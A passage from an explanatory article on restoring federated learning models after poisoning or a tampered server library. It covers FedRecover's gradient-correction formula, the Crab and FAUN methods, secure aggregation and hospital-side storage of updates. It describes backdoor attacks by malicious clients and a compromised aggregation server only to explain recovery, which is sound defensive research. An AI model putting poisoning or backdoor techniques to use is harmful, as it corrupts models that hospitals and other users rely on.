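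Suppose the operator installed the altered library just before round 601 and the hospitals noticed after round 900. They return to the model from round 600 and must replace 300 rounds. They can easily redo round 601 if they kept their updates, because those updates started from a clean model. Averaging them correctly gives 0.61 instead of the tampered 0.66. In round 602, however, the hospitals trained from 0.66, so their stored updates don't quite fit a model at 0.61.

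These mismatches can add up. When Cao and colleagues removed malicious clients and simply replayed stored updates from the start of training, the resulting models did little better than random guessing.

### Estimating the missing updates with FedRecover

Cao and colleagues designed FedRecover to correct each stored update for the difference between the old model and the recovered one. It works with the gradient, the slope of a client's loss, which the client's update moves against:

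g_new = g_old + H · (w_recovered − w_original)

H measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. If a hospital's gradient was −0.30 at the tampered weight of 0.66 and H is 0.5, its estimated gradient at 0.61 is −0.30 + 0.5 × (0.61 − 0.66) = −0.325. The server can't calculate H exactly for a large model, so it approximates the effect of H from recent rounds in which it knows both gradients.

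To stop errors from building up, the server requests real updates from the clients in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that, and in the last five. It also requests them whenever an estimate looks too large. The fixed schedule requires the clients to train in about 222 of 2,000 rounds, or 11%.

In one test on handwritten digits, 40 of 100 clients were malicious and the backdoor worked every time. FedRecover reduced the attack success rate to 1% with an ordinary error rate of 7%, the same as full retraining. It also saved the clients 88% of the work. Cao and colleagues also tried training the poisoned model further on clean data, but this needed about 1,000 representative examples to do as well.

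FedRecover removes clients already identified as malicious, and it assumes that the server is uncompromised. When the aggregation library is at fault, there may be no client to remove. The rebuilt server could still use the formula to repeat the affected rounds with every client included, but Cao and colleagues did not test this. The stored history would also come from the compromised machine, so the hospitals would have to check it against their own copies or signed commitments. If the server had sent different models to different hospitals in the same round, the formula would need the model that each hospital received.

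Later methods need less storage or fewer rounds, but they also start from a list of malicious clients. *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) introduced Crab, which keeps records only from the rounds in which the model changed most and the clients that mattered most in them. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced FAUN, which computes updates that cancel the malicious ones. The paper reports attack success rates near zero on three datasets, after far fewer rounds than retraining would take.

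| Method | What the server has to keep | Where recovery starts |
|---|---|---|
| FedRecover | Every global model and every client's updates | The initial model |
| Crab | Selected models and updates | The latest model that the malicious clients had not affected much |
| FAUN | A short run of the malicious clients' updates, plus substitute data | The poisoned model |

*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) describes another method that estimates updates from stored history and periodically asks clients for exact updates. Crab chooses a starting point by measuring how strongly each saved model depends on the malicious clients. This would not work for an altered library, because if all the clients were honest, even a badly tampered model could appear safe.

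### What secure aggregation leaves to recover from

With secure aggregation, the server can keep only the total for each round, not the individual updates that FedRecover and Crab need. The total is enough to recompute the first affected round under FedAvg, but not to rerun a filter or remove a client that the hospitals later find was helping the attacker.

FedRecover's formula might still work on combined updates when the hospitals don't need to remove a participant. A weighted average of corrected gradients equals the weighted average gradient plus the weighted average correction, so the server could estimate the combined update directly. This would require the same hospitals to take part in each round, and it is also untested.

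A simpler solution is for each hospital to keep its own updates. For a model with a million weights, 1,000 rounds take up about 4 gigabytes per hospital. After a compromise, the hospitals can resend the saved updates through secure aggregation on the rebuilt server without revealing them. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who breaks into the server after training could steal the whole update history stored there, and keeping the updates at the hospitals also avoids this risk.

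Phones are unlikely to keep old updates, and many of those that took part will be offline or gone. The operator will usually have to return to a clean checkpoint and retrain with whichever phones are available. At 1,000 rounds a day, replacing 300 rounds would take about seven hours. If nobody can establish when the compromise began, the operator has to repeat all of the training.
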